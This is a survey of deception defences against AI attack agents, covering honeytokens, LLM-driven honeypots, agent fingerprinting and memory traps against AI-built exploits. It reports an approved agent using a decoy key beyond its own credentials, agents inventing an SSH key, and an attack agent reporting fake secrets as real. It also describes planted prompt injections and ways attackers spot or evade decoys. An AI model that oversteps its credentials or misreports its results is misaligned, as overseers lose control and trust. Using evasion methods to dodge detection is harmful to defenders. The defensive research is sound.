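Agents contacted a decoy in all 59 runs. If the runs were independent, that is compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 5% under the same conditions. Those conditions were favourable, though, because every run also contained nine context bombs, which are traps meant to mislead or delay the agent, and some of these may have led agents towards decoys. The bombs probably also caused much of the low success rate, since agents reached an objective in 58 of 60 runs without traps. The times to the first objective, with medians between 12 and 48 minutes,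 are therefore a poor guide to how much warning an ordinary honeytoken would give.

Brucato (2026), in *Webinar*, reports that Tracebit tested ten models in AWS in a June 2026 benchmark, and that they took 14 minutes on average to get administrator rights. The decoys gave a median of eight minutes' warning before the agent's first critical action. Smith (2026), in *New Features*, adds that 95.9% of the agents that got administrator rights had touched a decoy before that action, with a median first contact in under two minutes. About one in 24 of these agents therefore gave no warning in time. The 95.9% excludes agents that did damage without getting administrator rights. The size of the study is also unclear, because both pages give 951 runs but a footnote on Smith's mentions only 599 scored runs.

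Cox (2026), in *Context bombs*, calls the result reassuring but also "sobering". The eight-minute head start could be gone before anyone saw the alert if it took as long to arrive as alerts from Canarytokens' AWS keys sometimes do.

Tracebit also found that decoys alone did not stop its agents. The comparison runs in *Making attacking agents pay* (2026) had standard decoys but no context bombs, and nobody responded to the alerts. Agents reached an objective in 70 of those 71 runs, and did so within five minutes in 41 of them.

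### Why the contact rates differ

Ghifiardi's first agent touched none of the decoys beside the real leak, while ARTEX touched a decoy in every run, most likely because they had different goals. Ghifiardi's agent was looking for one set of records and could stop when it had them. In its July 2026 study *Context Bombs*, Tracebit told its agents to explore the environment fully and maximise their impact. ARTEX is thorough even without such an instruction, because it keeps count of what it has tested. One of Tracebit's screenshots shows that it had covered 248 of 349 resources and that its planner had created a task to review the rest. An agent that works through its list this way will reach most decoys eventually.

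The environments also differed. Ghifiardi's debugging page exposed everything the agent needed in one step. Tracebit's AWS account in July contained about 300 resources, and many of the attacks required several steps, such as moving from one user's permissions to another's. An agent has to list and read many resources to find such a route, so it has more chances to read a decoy. In that study, a single decoy secret raised an alert in every run in which an agent completed an attack. But agents did so in only 15% of runs with the decoy, because its text was designed to halt the model.

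Some of the gap comes from what each study counted as contact. Tracebit's decoy secrets raise an alert when an agent reads them, whereas Ghifiardi's gateway acted when an agent used the fake key. By Tracebit's standard, his 60-session study would have had contact in all 20 sessions with the decoy instead of 19. The models also differed greatly in size, but it is hard to say whether this raises or lowers contact. A stronger model may explore more, but Tracebit says it has found more capable models harder to deceive.

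Tracebit argues that agents touch decoys because they try everything they can reach, since computing is cheap and hesitation gains them nothing. That fits ARTEX well, but Ghifiardi's agent is a counterexample, and an operator who already knows which database they want can give an agent equally narrow instructions. Tracebit's contact rates therefore apply to agents that explore widely, and the detection formula from the previous section should not use them for every intruder. A defender can prepare for both types by putting some decoys where a focused agent must look, for instance in place of a leaked key, and spreading others among the resources that a thorough agent will list.

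### Responding to an alert

The right response depends on what the alert identifies. When an agent reads a decoy secret in AWS, the log shows which AWS identity made the request, and the defender can suspend that identity. If a production service also uses that identity, suspending it will stop the service. When somebody uses a fake key that was planted on a laptop, the alert may show only which laptop the key came from. The defender then has to isolate the laptop and replace the real credentials that were on it. Disabling the fake key achieves nothing because it never gave access to anything.

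Ghifiardi's cloud test shows how software can respond to an intruder automatically. The honeypot program OpenCanary logged and reported an attempt to sign in to a decoy service. A second program checked that the report came from OpenCanary's network address, removed the password the intruder had typed, and signed the report with a secret it shared with the gateway. The gateway checked the signature, confirmed that the report was no more than 30 seconds old and not a duplicate, and blocked the intruder.

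In the test, the system rejected a forged report from the attacking client. The client also tried to evade its block by claiming a different address in its requests, but this failed because the gateway checked only the actual network connection.

Ghifiardi gave the attacking client a valid key so that only the alert could lead to a refusal. The gateway blocked the client 13 milliseconds after OpenCanary logged the sign-in. The 303 milliseconds from sign-in to first refusal included the time the test program needed. An earlier version took 266 milliseconds. These are two measurements on a quiet machine, so a busy system could be slower.

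In one of the group tests, the three agents that had used the fake key sent another 58 requests during the 15-minute block, some of them minutes later, and the gateway refused them all. In a later version, the gateway renewed the block whenever a new alert arrived, so an intruder who kept touching decoys would stay locked out. The block mainly gives a person time to investigate, because a patient intruder could wait 15 minutes and return, or return sooner if somebody restarted the gateway, which kept its list of blocked clients only in memory.

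Identifying a client by its network connection has a drawback too, because everyone in an office may share one public address, and blocking one intruder would then block them all. In the group tests, Ghifiardi avoided this by giving each agent its own signed identity. A defender can do the same for registered clients but not for strangers.

### Innocent agents that take the bait

Ghifiardi's most awkward result is that the legitimate agent described earlier used a fake key instead of its own and was locked out. It sent the gateway the same requests a thief would have sent, so no rule based on those requests could have told the two apart. In another group test, a legitimate agent running on a different model saw the fake key and did not use it. Two runs are far too few to estimate how often legitimate agents use decoy keys, but the lockout shows that using one does not prove bad intent.

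This is a good argument for keeping automatic responses narrow and reversible. A 15-minute block briefly delays an honest client, while deleting its account or shutting down every service it uses could do far more harm than the average intrusion attempt. Ghifiardi recommends treating the use of bait as a strong but not conclusive signal. A defender can still take harsher steps once a person has checked, or once the same client has done something that no legitimate task would explain.

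Companies may run into the problem often, because many now use coding agents. Smith says that these agents run on engineers' laptops with real cloud credentials and read everything they can reach, including decoys. Four days earlier, in the July study, Tracebit had suggested that an agent troubleshooting a problem would more likely read only the secret it needed. Each description may fit some agents. A company can check how its own agents behave by running them near a few decoys before it connects any automatic response. Some developers want their own agents to trip honeytokens if the agents exceed their task, as in Anthropic's *Containing AI agents with honeytokens* (2026).

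Telling approved agents which decoys to avoid should prevent many false alerts. Zeltser lists his fake tool server as disabled in his coding assistant's settings, because the assistant would otherwise connect to it at the start of every session. Tracebit instructs approved agents to avoid its decoys, and labels each alert involving AI by whether the agent was approved. However, anyone who can read the laptop's settings can see that its owner has disabled a server called "vault", and may guess that it is a decoy. An intruder who takes over an approved assistant, or runs the same product, may also trigger alerts labelled as approved, so the defender still has to investigate those.

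## Running decoy servers

A defender can learn more from a decoy server than from a honeytoken alert, because the server records every request or command an intruder sends to it. An agent busy with the decoy may also leave the real systems alone for a while. The defender has to maintain the server and make sure that an intruder cannot use it to attack anything else.

### Three ways to build one

The simplest decoy server, called a low-interaction honeypot, matches each request against a list of rules and returns a fixed reply, such as a login page that rejects every password. It costs little to run and is hard to take over, because there is almost no working system behind it, but it is easy to recognise. According to Bridges and colleagues, Morishita and colleagues wrote 20 signatures for the default replies of open-source honeypots and found more than 19,000 such honeypots on the internet.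 Cowrie is more realistic because it lets intruders log in and type commands in an imitation file system, but its default settings can also reveal that it is a decoy.

Realism matters less if the defender only wants an alarm. An agent usually has to connect to a server to recognise it as a decoy, and on an internal network that connection sets off the alarm. On the public internet, a connection is weak evidence of an attack because scanners connect to everything. A decoy there has to keep the intruder engaged before the defender learns anything useful.

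The second option is a high-interaction honeypot, a full system left open to attack. It runs a real operating system and applications with real weaknesses, so its replies are consistent, though a machine with no users and no old files can still look odd. It also takes the most work to run, because somebody has to watch it and rebuild it after each break-in. An intruder who takes it over can use it to attack the defender's other systems or somebody else's, so the defender has to keep real credentials off it and restrict its outgoing connections before any intruder arrives.

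In the third option, a language model writes the replies. A small server program passes each request to the model, which makes up what a real system would have returned. If an intruder deletes a database table, the model returns a message confirming the deletion, although there was never a database. Bridges and colleagues explain that researchers hope this will combine the realism of a full system with the low risk of a thin imitation. The intruder has no machine to take over, as long as the defender gives the model no tools or real secrets. An intruder can still try to manipulate the model with text. The defender also needs a spending limit, because an intruder can run up the bill by sending thousands of requests.

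### AI agents against imitation web services

*Honeyval* (Vero, Kaczmarczyck and colleagues, 2026) tested thin imitations and model-written replies against AI agents. The researchers chose 16 backend applications, the parts of a web service that handle data behind the visible pages, and gave the agents a goal for each, such as deleting a database table or changing an administrator's password. The attackers were Claude Code, Gemini CLI and a simple agent that the researchers built and ran with two different models. All of them could stop and report a suspected honeypot. The researchers used five fairly cheap models in turn to write the honeypot's replies. For comparison, they wrote a rule-based honeypot for each application.

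The agents sent an average of 78.5 requests to the honeypots with model-written replies and 30.7 to the rule-based ones. The gap depended heavily on the agent. The simple agent running Gemini 3 Flash stopped after about 12 requests to the rule-based honeypots, but sent between 57 and 93 when a model wrote the replies. Gemini CLI sent about 51 requests to the rule-based honeypots and 82 to 92 to those with model-written replies.

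The agents recognised the rule-based honeypots in most cases, but flagged only 24% of those with model-written replies. They usually cited inconsistencies, such as a reply that contradicted an earlier one. Gemini CLI flagged more honeypots than the other agents, but it also flagged many real applications, so its verdicts were of little use. The agents were otherwise competent attackers, and succeeded in 59% to 99% of runs against real, vulnerable versions of the same applications.

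On average, an agent cost 3.5 times as much to run as the honeypot it attacked, even though the honeypot inefficiently reread the whole conversation before each reply. The ratio was lower when the attacker used a cheap model. The defender also gains less if the attacker isn't paying for the model, and the thief who tried stolen keys on Amazon's AI service was looking for a model to use at someone else's expense.

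Slow replies were the main weakness. The median reply took 3.3 to 13.7 seconds, depending on the model, and agents repeatedly cited the delay as a sign of a honeypot. In a further test against Gemini CLI, a faster kind of model cut the delay to 0.6 seconds, and reusing stored replies cut it to 0.2 seconds. But stored replies were more likely to contradict what the agent had already done, and the detection rate rose from 50% to 79%.

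Changing the honeypot's instructions involved a similar trade-off. When Vero and colleagues told the model to convince attackers that the application was secure, the average interaction grew to 102 requests, but the agents flagged 45% of the honeypots.

The long interactions are useful for studying an attacker, which was the purpose of the test, but they are weaker evidence that a honeypot delays one. At three seconds per reply, 78 requests take about four minutes if the agent sends them one at a time. The agents also had no real target to attack instead, so the study could not show whether a honeypot would have kept them away from one.

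### Telling an agent from a script or a person

A defender who knows that the visitor is an AI agent can, for example, cut it off automatically instead of waiting for an analyst. Response time helps rule out a person, who would read and type more slowly than an agent or a script. The defender can also plant instructions that an agent may follow but a script would ignore.

Reworr and Volkov (2025), in *LLM Agent Honeypot*, used both hidden requests and response times to detect AI agents. They modified Cowrie so that its welcome message, some of its files and the output of common commands contained requests addressed to a language model. One request was to run a made-up command, "cat8193". Another was to supply the command's key, which was the name of the first US president. A person could work out the answer, "Washington", but a script could not, so the researchers also measured how long each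 visitor took. Their own test agents, running GPT-4o, typically answered within 1.7 seconds. Most of the ordinary bots that visited the honeypot were just as fast, so timing alone cannot distinguish an agent from a script.

Reworr and Volkov put the honeypot on ten internet addresses in various countries for about three months and gave it tempting names, including one that suggested an Israeli defence project. It recorded 8,130,731 interaction attempts, and eight of them looked as if they came from AI agents. In one, the visitor followed the planted request and had a median response time of 1.7 seconds. In another, the visitor also did so but often took more than ten seconds between commands, and Reworr and Volkov think this was probably a person.

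Eight agents in 8.1 million attempts is about one in a million. This is good evidence that scripts made up nearly all the traffic to servers of this kind at the time. Even if the planted requests had caught only one agent in ten, there would have been about 80 agents, or one for every 100,000 attempts.

The data is much weaker evidence of how many attackers were using AI. The total counts attempts, and a single script can make thousands. An agent that ignored the planted requests would have looked like a script, and an operator targeting a particular company would have had no reason to visit a random server. The data also ends in January 2025, well before ARTEX's release, so the count cannot describe the situation in late 2026.

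The timing test may also be less reliable now. A model that reasons at length before each command could take longer than 1.7 seconds and be mistaken for a person. An agent's operator could also add delays on purpose, although that would slow a mass attack.

In September 2026 Thinkst released Agent Provocateur, a decoy web service that openly questions visiting agents. It greets an agent, offers to help with its task, and then asks what it plans to do next, which user account it is running under and what its machine's network hardware address is. The service only imitates a model, so it is cheap to run. A defender can also leave a text file describing the service on a shared drive, to draw in agents that read it.

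Thinkst reports that agents running various open and frontier models fell for the decoy "100% of the time" on its internal test networks. This is weak evidence so far, because Thinkst sells the product and its announcement does not give the number of runs or describe the networks. The agents' answers can also be unreliable. In one example from Thinkst, the service asked an agent to identify its SSH key, a credential for remote logins, and the agent made one up. The answer still showed that an agent was present, but it would have been useless for tracing the attacker.

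### Identifying the model and the harness

Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026), in *Say Shibboleth*, tried to reliably identify which model was driving an attack and which harness it was running in, using only what the agent sent to the decoy. This information could help a defender link one attack to another, or find out which defences work against the software attackers use, but it doesn't identify the person behind an attack.

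Their decoys hold something an agent is trying to get, such as deployment keys, and require it to provide information along the way. One decoy is a fake tool server that opens a connection only when the client names the model it runs. Agents often give a false name, usually that of a retired model such as GPT-4o. In one run, an agent running Grok 4.6 tried to connect 123 times under 69 different names. The researchers made a list of common false names and placeholders, and took the first name that was not on it. This identified the right model in 89% of runs, compared with 76% when they took the first name the agent gave.

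When an agent gives no usable name, the decoy tries to identify the model from the agent's writing. To get the keys, the agent must write several short texts, such as a log entry and a rollback note. A program counts the short sequences of letters in them and picks the known model whose past texts have the most similar counts. With 15 models to choose from, a random guess would be right 7% of the time. Using writing alone, the program identified the right model in 45% of runs on the fake tool server and 54% on a fake change-approval desk. Combining names and writing raised accuracy to 91% and 92%, and it stayed at 90% or more when the researchers tested on a harness or a type of task that they had left out of the samples.

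The harness leaves different traces. One decoy leaks three credentials, each in a different format. Some harnesses partly hide credentials before the model can read them. Which formats they hide varies by harness, so the credential the agent later tries to use helps narrow down the harness. The decoy also leaves one request unanswered for 150 seconds and records when the client gives up, because harnesses have different time limits. These clues identified the right harness in 92% of runs. However, the test covered only four harnesses, and one of them, Claude Code, ran only with Claude Opus 5, so the results cannot fully separate that harness's traces from the model's.

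An operator can try to defeat this by telling the agent to give a false model name. When Pasquini and colleagues did this, the agents gave the false name in 92% of runs, and accuracy fell to 8%. Accuracy recovered to 79% when the researchers accepted a name only if they had writing samples for that model, and otherwise relied on the agent's writing. But the false names they chose belonged to models for which they had no samples. An operator who chose the name of a model the defender had samples for would probably get past this check.

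Pasquini and colleagues also compared their connection rule with a planted instruction of the kind that Reworr and Volkov had used. The connection rule got the right model name in 14 of 15 runs, while the planted instruction got it in none of 30. Every agent that met the instruction described it as a prompt injection, and in 12 of the 21 runs where the researchers could check, the agent then called the server a honeypot or trap. Yet across the 30 runs, the agents sent 27 messages with empty or false contents to the address in the instruction. A planted instruction may therefore still reveal that a language model is present, but it is also likely to show the agent that the server is a decoy.

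The researchers have put a few of these decoys on the internet. In one recorded attack, the decoy identified the attacker as DeepSeek-V4.1 running in DeepSeek's own harness. Their tests had included neither the model nor the harness. In a live attack, the defender usually can't check whether such an identification is correct, as they could in a test.

### Luring an agent away from a real weakness

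A decoy server may also protect a real one by attracting the agent. How well this works seems to depend on what happens after the agent finds the decoy.

*AgentTrap* (Wang, Yu and Sun, 2026) tested a decoy web address placed beside one with a real weakness. No normal user would request the decoy address. When an agent requested it, a language model wrote replies that hinted at a weakness there, and made the hints stronger as the agent pursued them. The researchers ran eight attack agents with two models each, three times per combination. The agents exploited the real weakness in 46 of 48 runs without a decoy, in 44 with a decoy that always gave the same reply, and in 38 with the adaptive one. Two agents accounted for six of the eight successes that the adaptive decoy prevented, and it made little or no difference to most of the others.

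*AgentSnare* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) got a much larger effect by building an entire decoy machine during the attack. Page comments and other places that attackers routinely check mention a maintenance login, which leads to the decoy. When an agent looks for a file that does not exist, a language model invents one that fits what the agent has been looking for. Ordinary software then stores the file, so the agent sees the same contents if it looks again. This avoids many of the contradictions that gave away honeypots in Honeyval. The researchers trained a small model for this job by having another model play the attacker and keeping the inventions that kept it occupied longest. The result runs on a single graphics card and answers a typical command in 0.16 seconds.

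They tested the system on 15 web applications with known vulnerabilities. Four models each made three attempts to attack every application. The table counts how many of the 60 model-application pairs had at least one successful attempt against the real application.

| Defence | Pairs in which the real application fell |
|---|---|
| None | 29 of 60 |
| 13 traps planted in advance | 29 of 60 |
| Cowrie | 19 of 60 |
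| HoneyLLMd, an older honeypot with model-written replies | 13 of 60 |
| AgentSnare | 0 of 60 |

With AgentSnare in place, the agents spent half of their actions on the decoy. They also based 648 of their 724 valid claims of success on evidence found there. However, each run ended after at most 200 actions, and a real operator could let the agent continue. The real weakness also stayed open, so the application was safe only as long as the agents preferred the decoy.

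### Moving a confirmed attacker to a copy

Roh and colleagues use decoys to identify an attacker. A router then sends all the attacker's further requests to an isolated copy of the application, so the attacker can no longer reach the real one. Researchers proposed "shadow honeypots" of this kind in 2005, but used an anomaly detector to identify attackers.

The defence works in several steps:

1. Before any attack, an AI agent reads the application's source code and lists up to ten places where an attack seems likely.
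2. A second agent uses the list to plan decoys, such as fake pages, fake credentials and hints that lead to them. Software checks that each decoy page has an address that the real application does not use.
3. During operation, the router treats every client as normal at first. It marks a client as suspect if a request looks like an attack, or if the client asks for many pages that do not exist.
4. The router confirms the client as an attacker if it opens a decoy, uses a fake credential, or sends an attack to one of the places on the list.
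5. Every new request from that client then goes to the copy, which has its own network, storage and fake secret. The router never moves a client back.

The AI agents work only in the first two steps, which cost about $2 and took 7 to 16 minutes per application. The defender also has to run the copy, which is risky because it is a full system left open to attack. Working exploits succeeded on the copy, so the defence depends on isolating it properly.

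The study has three arms: no defence, the static plan described above, and an augmented version. The augmented version adds a language model that invents new decoys on the copy during the attack, extra rules for confirming a client sooner, and a check that stops the real secret from leaving the application. Claude Opus 4.8 attacked 40 applications from CVE-Bench, a public collection of web applications with known vulnerabilities. ARTEX, running a DeepSeek model, attacked the same 40 and then 20 new ones that had played no part in designing the defence. Each attacker had one counted run per application and arm, and they ended as follows:

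| Attacker | Arm | Real application compromised | Exploit worked only on the copy | No working exploit | Invalid or unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, 40 applications | No defence | 26 | – | 14 | 0 |
| | Static plan | 5 | not recorded | not recorded | 0 |
| | Augmented | 1 | not recorded | not recorded | 0 |
| ARTEX, same 40 | No defence | 20 | – | 18 | 2 |
| | Static plan | 0 | 14 | 17 | 9 |
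| | Augmented | 0 | 21 | 17 | 2 |
| ARTEX, 20 new | No defence | 15 | – | 5 | 0 |
| | Static plan | 0 | 12 | 8 | 0 |
| | Augmented | 0 | 14 | 6 | 0 |

ARTEX never compromised a real application in either defended arm, but it still found and exploited weaknesses in many of the copies, so the defence mostly changed which machines its exploits hit.

The static plan did far better than the 13 planted traps in the AgentSnare study, which had no effect on the number of successful attacks. Roh and colleagues fitted their decoys to each application, but the more important difference is probably their router. Once an agent opened a single decoy, the router cut it off from the real application for the rest of the run, whereas an agent could ignore or abandon the planted traps and continue with the real target.

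Opus 4.8 got through the augmented version once instead of five times, but a difference that small could easily be chance. Against ARTEX, the augmented version could not improve on the static plan, which had already reduced compromises to zero. The extra model starts only after the router has moved the attacker, so it can do little to protect the real application. It cost a further $1.80 to $1.90 per attack.

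The main risk comes before the router confirms an attacker. In the static arm, the router took a median of six requests and 27 seconds to confirm ARTEX on the CVE-Bench applications. In 2 of 31 valid runs, some attack requests reached the real application before that, but they did no damage. In the slowest case, ARTEX sent more than 31,000 requests over 133 seconds before it opened a decoy, but those requests happened to go to an address that did not exist. The planning agent had listed the place that was actually vulnerable in only 22 of 39 applications, so the defence often relied on ARTEX touching something else first. An agent that went straight to the weakness might get through, as one did in Ghifiardi's first test.

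The copy can also mislead the attacker's operator. In the two defended arms, ARTEX reported a planted secret as genuine in 30 of 110 valid runs, and in 20 of those it had no working exploit. In one run it worked out that a leaked administrator password was a decoy, then reported a fake key from the same file as real. Opus 4.8 never submitted a planted secret in 80 runs. The two attackers had different instructions and ways of reporting, so the model may not explain the difference in results.

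In the tests, the router could identify every request from the attacker because the attacker had its own entrance. A public website would have to rely on addresses or login sessions, and would treat an attacker who changed both as a new client. The router could also wrongly confirm an innocent user as an attacker and leave them in a fake application indefinitely. It never made this mistake with the harmless crawler that the researchers ran after each defended run, but the crawler only followed links, while real users also log in, search and upload files.

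Roh and colleagues did not test a router that blocks confirmed attackers instead of diverting them to a copy of the application. Such a router would act on the same signals at the same moment, so it should protect the real application about as well, without the expense and danger of running a copy. The argument for diversion is that a blocked agent can easily tell it has failed, and its operator can quickly send another from a new address, while a diverted agent may continue until its time runs out and return false results. That advantage is plausible, but the study did not measure whether diversion leads to fewer successful attacks than blocking.

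## Placing traps in program memory and code

A decoy key or server works only if the intruder takes an interest in it. Traps inside a program can catch intruders who want to avoid them, because an attack on the program's memory usually has to touch places that normal execution never touches. An attacker who knows that such a trap exists can still set it off if they do not know where it is or what secret it checks.

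### How a memory-corruption attack works

Programs written in C and C++ do not automatically check that data fits into the space reserved for it. Suppose a server reserves 64 bytes for a username and copies in whatever a visitor sends. A 100-byte name overwrites the next 36 bytes of memory. If the name is on the stack, where a program keeps each function's temporary data, those bytes may include the return address, which is the location of the code the processor runs when the function ends. An attacker who controls the return address can choose what the program does next.

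This kind of bug is called a buffer overflow. Another common kind is the use-after-free, in which a program frees a block of memory but keeps using it after other data, possibly the attacker's, has replaced the original contents.

Turning such a bug into a working attack takes several steps, which *ExploitBench* (2026) describes as a ladder. The attacker triggers the faulty line, turns the fault into a crash, finds out where things are in memory, gains the ability to write anywhere in memory, and finally takes control. The third step is necessary because modern systems use address randomisation, which loads the parts of a program at random addresses each time it starts. AI models can now climb much of this ladder. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) explains that Anthropic's main concern about its Mythos Preview model was that it could build the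 separate pieces of an attack and also combine them into a complete one.

A wrong guess on the way up usually touches the wrong memory, so that is where defenders put traps.

### Guard pages, canaries and poisoned zones

Operating systems allocate memory in pages, commonly 4 kilobytes each on PCs and 16 on iPhones. A guard page is one the system has marked as forbidden, so any access to it stops the program. If a guard page follows a large buffer, an overflow past the end of the buffer hits it at once.

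Guard pages waste memory on small blocks. A 64-byte username on its own 16-kilobyte page would take up 256 times the memory it needs, not counting the guard page. An attacker can also skip over the guard page if the bug lets them write at a chosen distance from the buffer.

A stack canary, which is unrelated to a canary token, is a secret value that protects against overflows of small buffers on the stack. The program places it between a function's data and its return address, so an overflow that runs up to the return address has to overwrite the canary first. The program checks the canary before using the return address and stops if the value has changed. On a typical 64-bit system, 56 bits of the canary are unpredictable, so a blind guess has about a 1 in 70 quadrillion chance of being right.

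That figure assumes the attacker has to guess the whole secret at once. Some servers replace each crashed worker process with a copy that has the same canary, which lets an attacker work out the secret one piece at a time in a couple of thousand attempts at most. Choosing a new canary for every new worker prevents this. Even then, a canary does not help if the overflow damages other data without reaching the return address, or if the attacker has read the canary through a different bug.

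AddressSanitizer, a tool built into common compilers, is much more thorough than guard pages. It surrounds each block of memory with a "poisoned" zone of forbidden bytes, and poisons blocks the program has freed. It also adds a check before nearly every memory access, so it can protect individual bytes, while a guard page protects only whole pages. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents 898 real vulnerabilities to turn into working attacks. The team had to rebuild the ordinary programs in the collection without such checks, because the checks prevent an attack by stopping the program at the first memory violation.

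The checks slow programs down and use a lot of memory, so developers mostly reserve them for testing. An attacker who has the source code can also build a private copy with the checks switched on and use them to find bugs without alerting the defender. *FuzzingBrain-Bench V1* (2026) tests whether models can find inputs that crash open-source projects, and it uses AddressSanitizer to grade 53 of its 77 challenges. The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, found a bug in 60 of the 77.

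GWP-ASan reduces the overhead of guard pages enough for everyday use by protecting only a small random sample of a program's memory blocks. When a sampled block overflows, the program crashes and sends a report to its developers. If the tool samples one block in 1,000, a single attack has a 99.9% chance of going undetected. But if an attacker uses the same exploit on 1,000 machines, the chance of at least one report is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%, and on 3,000 machines it is about 95%. GWP-ASan may expose a mass campaign and let the developers fix the bug, but it will hardly ever protect a particular victim, and *GWP-ASan* (2023) states that the tool "is not a security mitigation mechanism".

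### Memory tags and automatic restarts

Memory tagging uses the processor to protect small blocks of memory all the time. Each block gets a secret tag, and every pointer to the block (a stored address the program uses to find it) carries the same tag. If the tags do not match, the processor prevents the access and the system can stop the program. Apple's *Memory Integrity Enforcement*, published in September 2025, describes a version that covers the core of the operating system and more than 70 other processes on the iPhone 17. Neighbouring blocks have different tags, so an overflow into the next block always fails. The system also changes a block's tag when it reuses the memory, which catches most use-after-free bugs.

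The tags are short, though. The security company 8kSec gives their length as four bits, which allows 16 values. An attacker who has to reach a block whose tag they do not know will therefore guess right about once in 16 attempts. If the program restarts after each crash with new tags, then

chance of getting through in n attempts = 1 − (15/16)^n

| Attempts before the defender stops the attack | Chance that the attacker gets through |
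|---|---|
| 1 | 6% |
| 3 | 18% |
| 10 | 48% |
| 50 | 96% |

If the first crash triggers a response, the trap stops 15 of every 16 such attacks. If the program just restarts, the attacker needs 16 attempts on average, which takes about half a minute at two seconds per restart. An attack that needs two separate correct guesses in the same run would take 256 attempts on average, or under nine minutes.

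Even with automatic restarts, the attacker has a 15 in 16 chance of causing at least one crash before getting through, and causes 15 on average. Anyone watching would see the program crash repeatedly within half a minute. If nothing reacts to the crashes, tags that could have stopped the attack only delay it.

A defender could keep a program switched off after a few crashes, but then anyone able to crash it could take the service down on purpose. Increasing the wait before each restart is a compromise. If the wait starts at one second and doubles every time, 15 crashes delay the attacker by about nine hours. Neither measure helps against an agent that makes one attempt on each of 1,000 devices. It would get through on about 60 of them, though it would cause about 940 crashes, which somebody might notice.

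A crash is also weaker evidence of an attack than the use of a decoy key. It proves that the program has a bug, but an innocent user may have triggered it by accident. Suppose a bug crashes an app on ten phones a day in ordinary use, and a spyware operator attacks one phone a week. Only about one crash report in 70 would come from the attack. Fifteen crashes on one phone within a minute would be far more suspicious.

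Tags must also stay secret, because an attacker who knows a tag does not need to guess it. Apple points to published research in which attackers could learn the tags on Google's Pixel phones from tiny differences in the processor's behaviour, without causing a crash. Apple also rejected a mode of the original design that reports violations after a delay, because the delay gives an attacker a short time to act. Tags do not stop an overflow that stays within a single block, which Apple considers rare.

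### AI agents against these protections

In ExploitGym, Wang and colleagues tested stack canaries against AI agents, but only in combination with address randomisation. Each agent had two hours per task, and the companies behind the strongest models had switched off the models' safeguards. With both defences off, Mythos Preview exploited 107 of the 520 vulnerabilities in ordinary programs, GPT-5.5 exploited 71 and GPT-5.4 exploited 38. The researchers then turned on both defences and retested each agent only on the tasks it had solved. Mythos Preview succeeded in 25 of its 107, GPT-5.5 in 10 of its 71 and GPT-5.4 in 2 of its 38. Four weaker models together had 30 successes without the defences and none with them.

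The defences clearly helped, though these numbers probably overstate the benefit slightly. An agent that solves a hard task once may fail the second time by chance, and Wang and colleagues did not let agents retry the tasks they had failed. The results also do not show how much of the benefit came from the canaries.

The test made attacks easier by letting agents ask for the target to be reset to a clean state and by having no defender react to crashes. Some agents got past address randomisation by narrowing the possible addresses down to a few and trying them. A limit on restarts would make this harder, but Wang and colleagues did not test one, so it is unclear how many of the 37 remaining successes it would have prevented.

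Apple's attack team spent five years trying to defeat the company's memory-tagging system and could not rebuild any of six real attacks to work against it. In May 2026, the security company Calif announced the first public attack to get past this defence on a Mac and take full control of the operating system. A Calif researcher found the bugs on 25 April, and the attack worked by 1 May. Mythos Preview helped find the bugs and develop the attack, but Calif says that bypassing such a new defence without human help "can be tricky" and that this was where its experts contributed.

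The attack was local, meaning that the intruder must already be able to run programs on the Mac. One team's success shows that experts with a strong model can get past memory tags quickly, but not how often an agent would manage this alone or how many crashes it would cause in the process.

### Booby traps in a randomised program

In 2013, Crane, Larsen and colleagues complained in *Booby Trapping Software* that defenders kept building thicker walls "without placing guards on those walls". They wanted programs to contain booby traps that could, for example, raise an alarm or block the sender.

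Booby traps work well in programs with randomised memory layouts. Attackers often string together fragments of code that the program already contains instead of injecting their own. If they don't know the fragments' addresses, they have to guess. A wrong guess normally crashes the program, and the attacker can guess again after it restarts. If the defender places booby traps at some of the wrong addresses, a wrong guess may end the attack.

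Suppose half the candidate addresses are traps. The chance that ten blind probes miss every trap is (1/2)^10, or about 0.1%. An attacker may not need ten probes, of course, if an early one finds the right fragment. To succeed, they have to find it before they hit any trap. With one useful fragment and T traps, all equally likely to come up first, the chance is

1 ÷ (T + 1)

With 500 traps, the attacker has about a 0.2% chance of hitting the fragment before a trap. Harmless addresses don't change this chance, however many there are, because they only delay the moment when the attacker hits one or the other.

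Booby traps have an advantage over memory tags when a program restarts automatically. The program can tolerate ordinary crashes and still react firmly to a trap, because normal execution should never reach one. A bug that sends the program to a random address could still trigger a trap by accident, so it would be sensible to make the first reaction reversible.

This protection disappears if the attacker learns the program's memory layout. A bug that lets an attacker read an address from memory may reveal where the useful code is, so they can go straight to it without touching a trap. A partial leak also helps the attacker. If it narrows the search to 16 addresses, eight of them traps, the chance of finding the fragment before hitting a trap rises from 0.2% to about 11%.

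Agents look for such leaks. In one ExploitGym task, GPT-5.4 started from a five-line program that crashed only a test version of V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. It found a way to read the memory of the normal version, used the addresses it found there to calculate where other code was, and took control. It did this with address randomisation and V8's other main protections turned off, and failed when they were on. Blind probing is therefore too simple a model of how a capable agent would attack, so the 0.1% figure is a best case for the defender.

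An attacker may also be able to download the program and study it. If every copy has the same layout, careful study of one reveals the traps in all of them, so each installation needs its own layout, preferably a new one each time the program starts.

### Honey-patches

Frederico Araujo, Kevin Hamlen and colleagues proposed a different kind of trap in 2014. A honey-patch fixes a known bug but pretends that the bug is still there. *Deception-Enhanced Threat Sensing for Resilient Intrusion Detection* illustrates this with a program that reads an item from a list without checking that the item exists. An ordinary patch adds a check and stops the program if the request goes past the end of the list. A honey-patch makes the same check but responds differently:

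```
if the requested item is past the end of the list:
    move this visitor to the decoy
read the item
```

The decoy is an isolated copy of the program that still contains the bug. The last line runs there as it did before the patch, and the attack seems to work. The defender can watch the intruder and feed them false data.

A honey-patch is a very good detector for the bug it covers. Innocent visitors hardly ever trigger it, apart from sending the occasional damaged file, and the check happens before any harm is done. This avoids a weakness of the router that Roh and colleagues tested, which sometimes let attack requests through before it had confirmed the attacker.

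A honey-patch covers only the bug it was written for, and agents do not always use the expected bug. Mythos Preview reached the protected secret in 226 ExploitGym tasks, but in 69 of them it exploited a different vulnerability from the one it was given. GPT-5.5 did the same in 90 of 210. Sometimes the agent came across a more useful bug nearby, and in rarer cases it decided the original could not be exploited and searched for another. A honey-patch on the original bug would have caught any of these 159 attacks only if the agent had tried that bug first.

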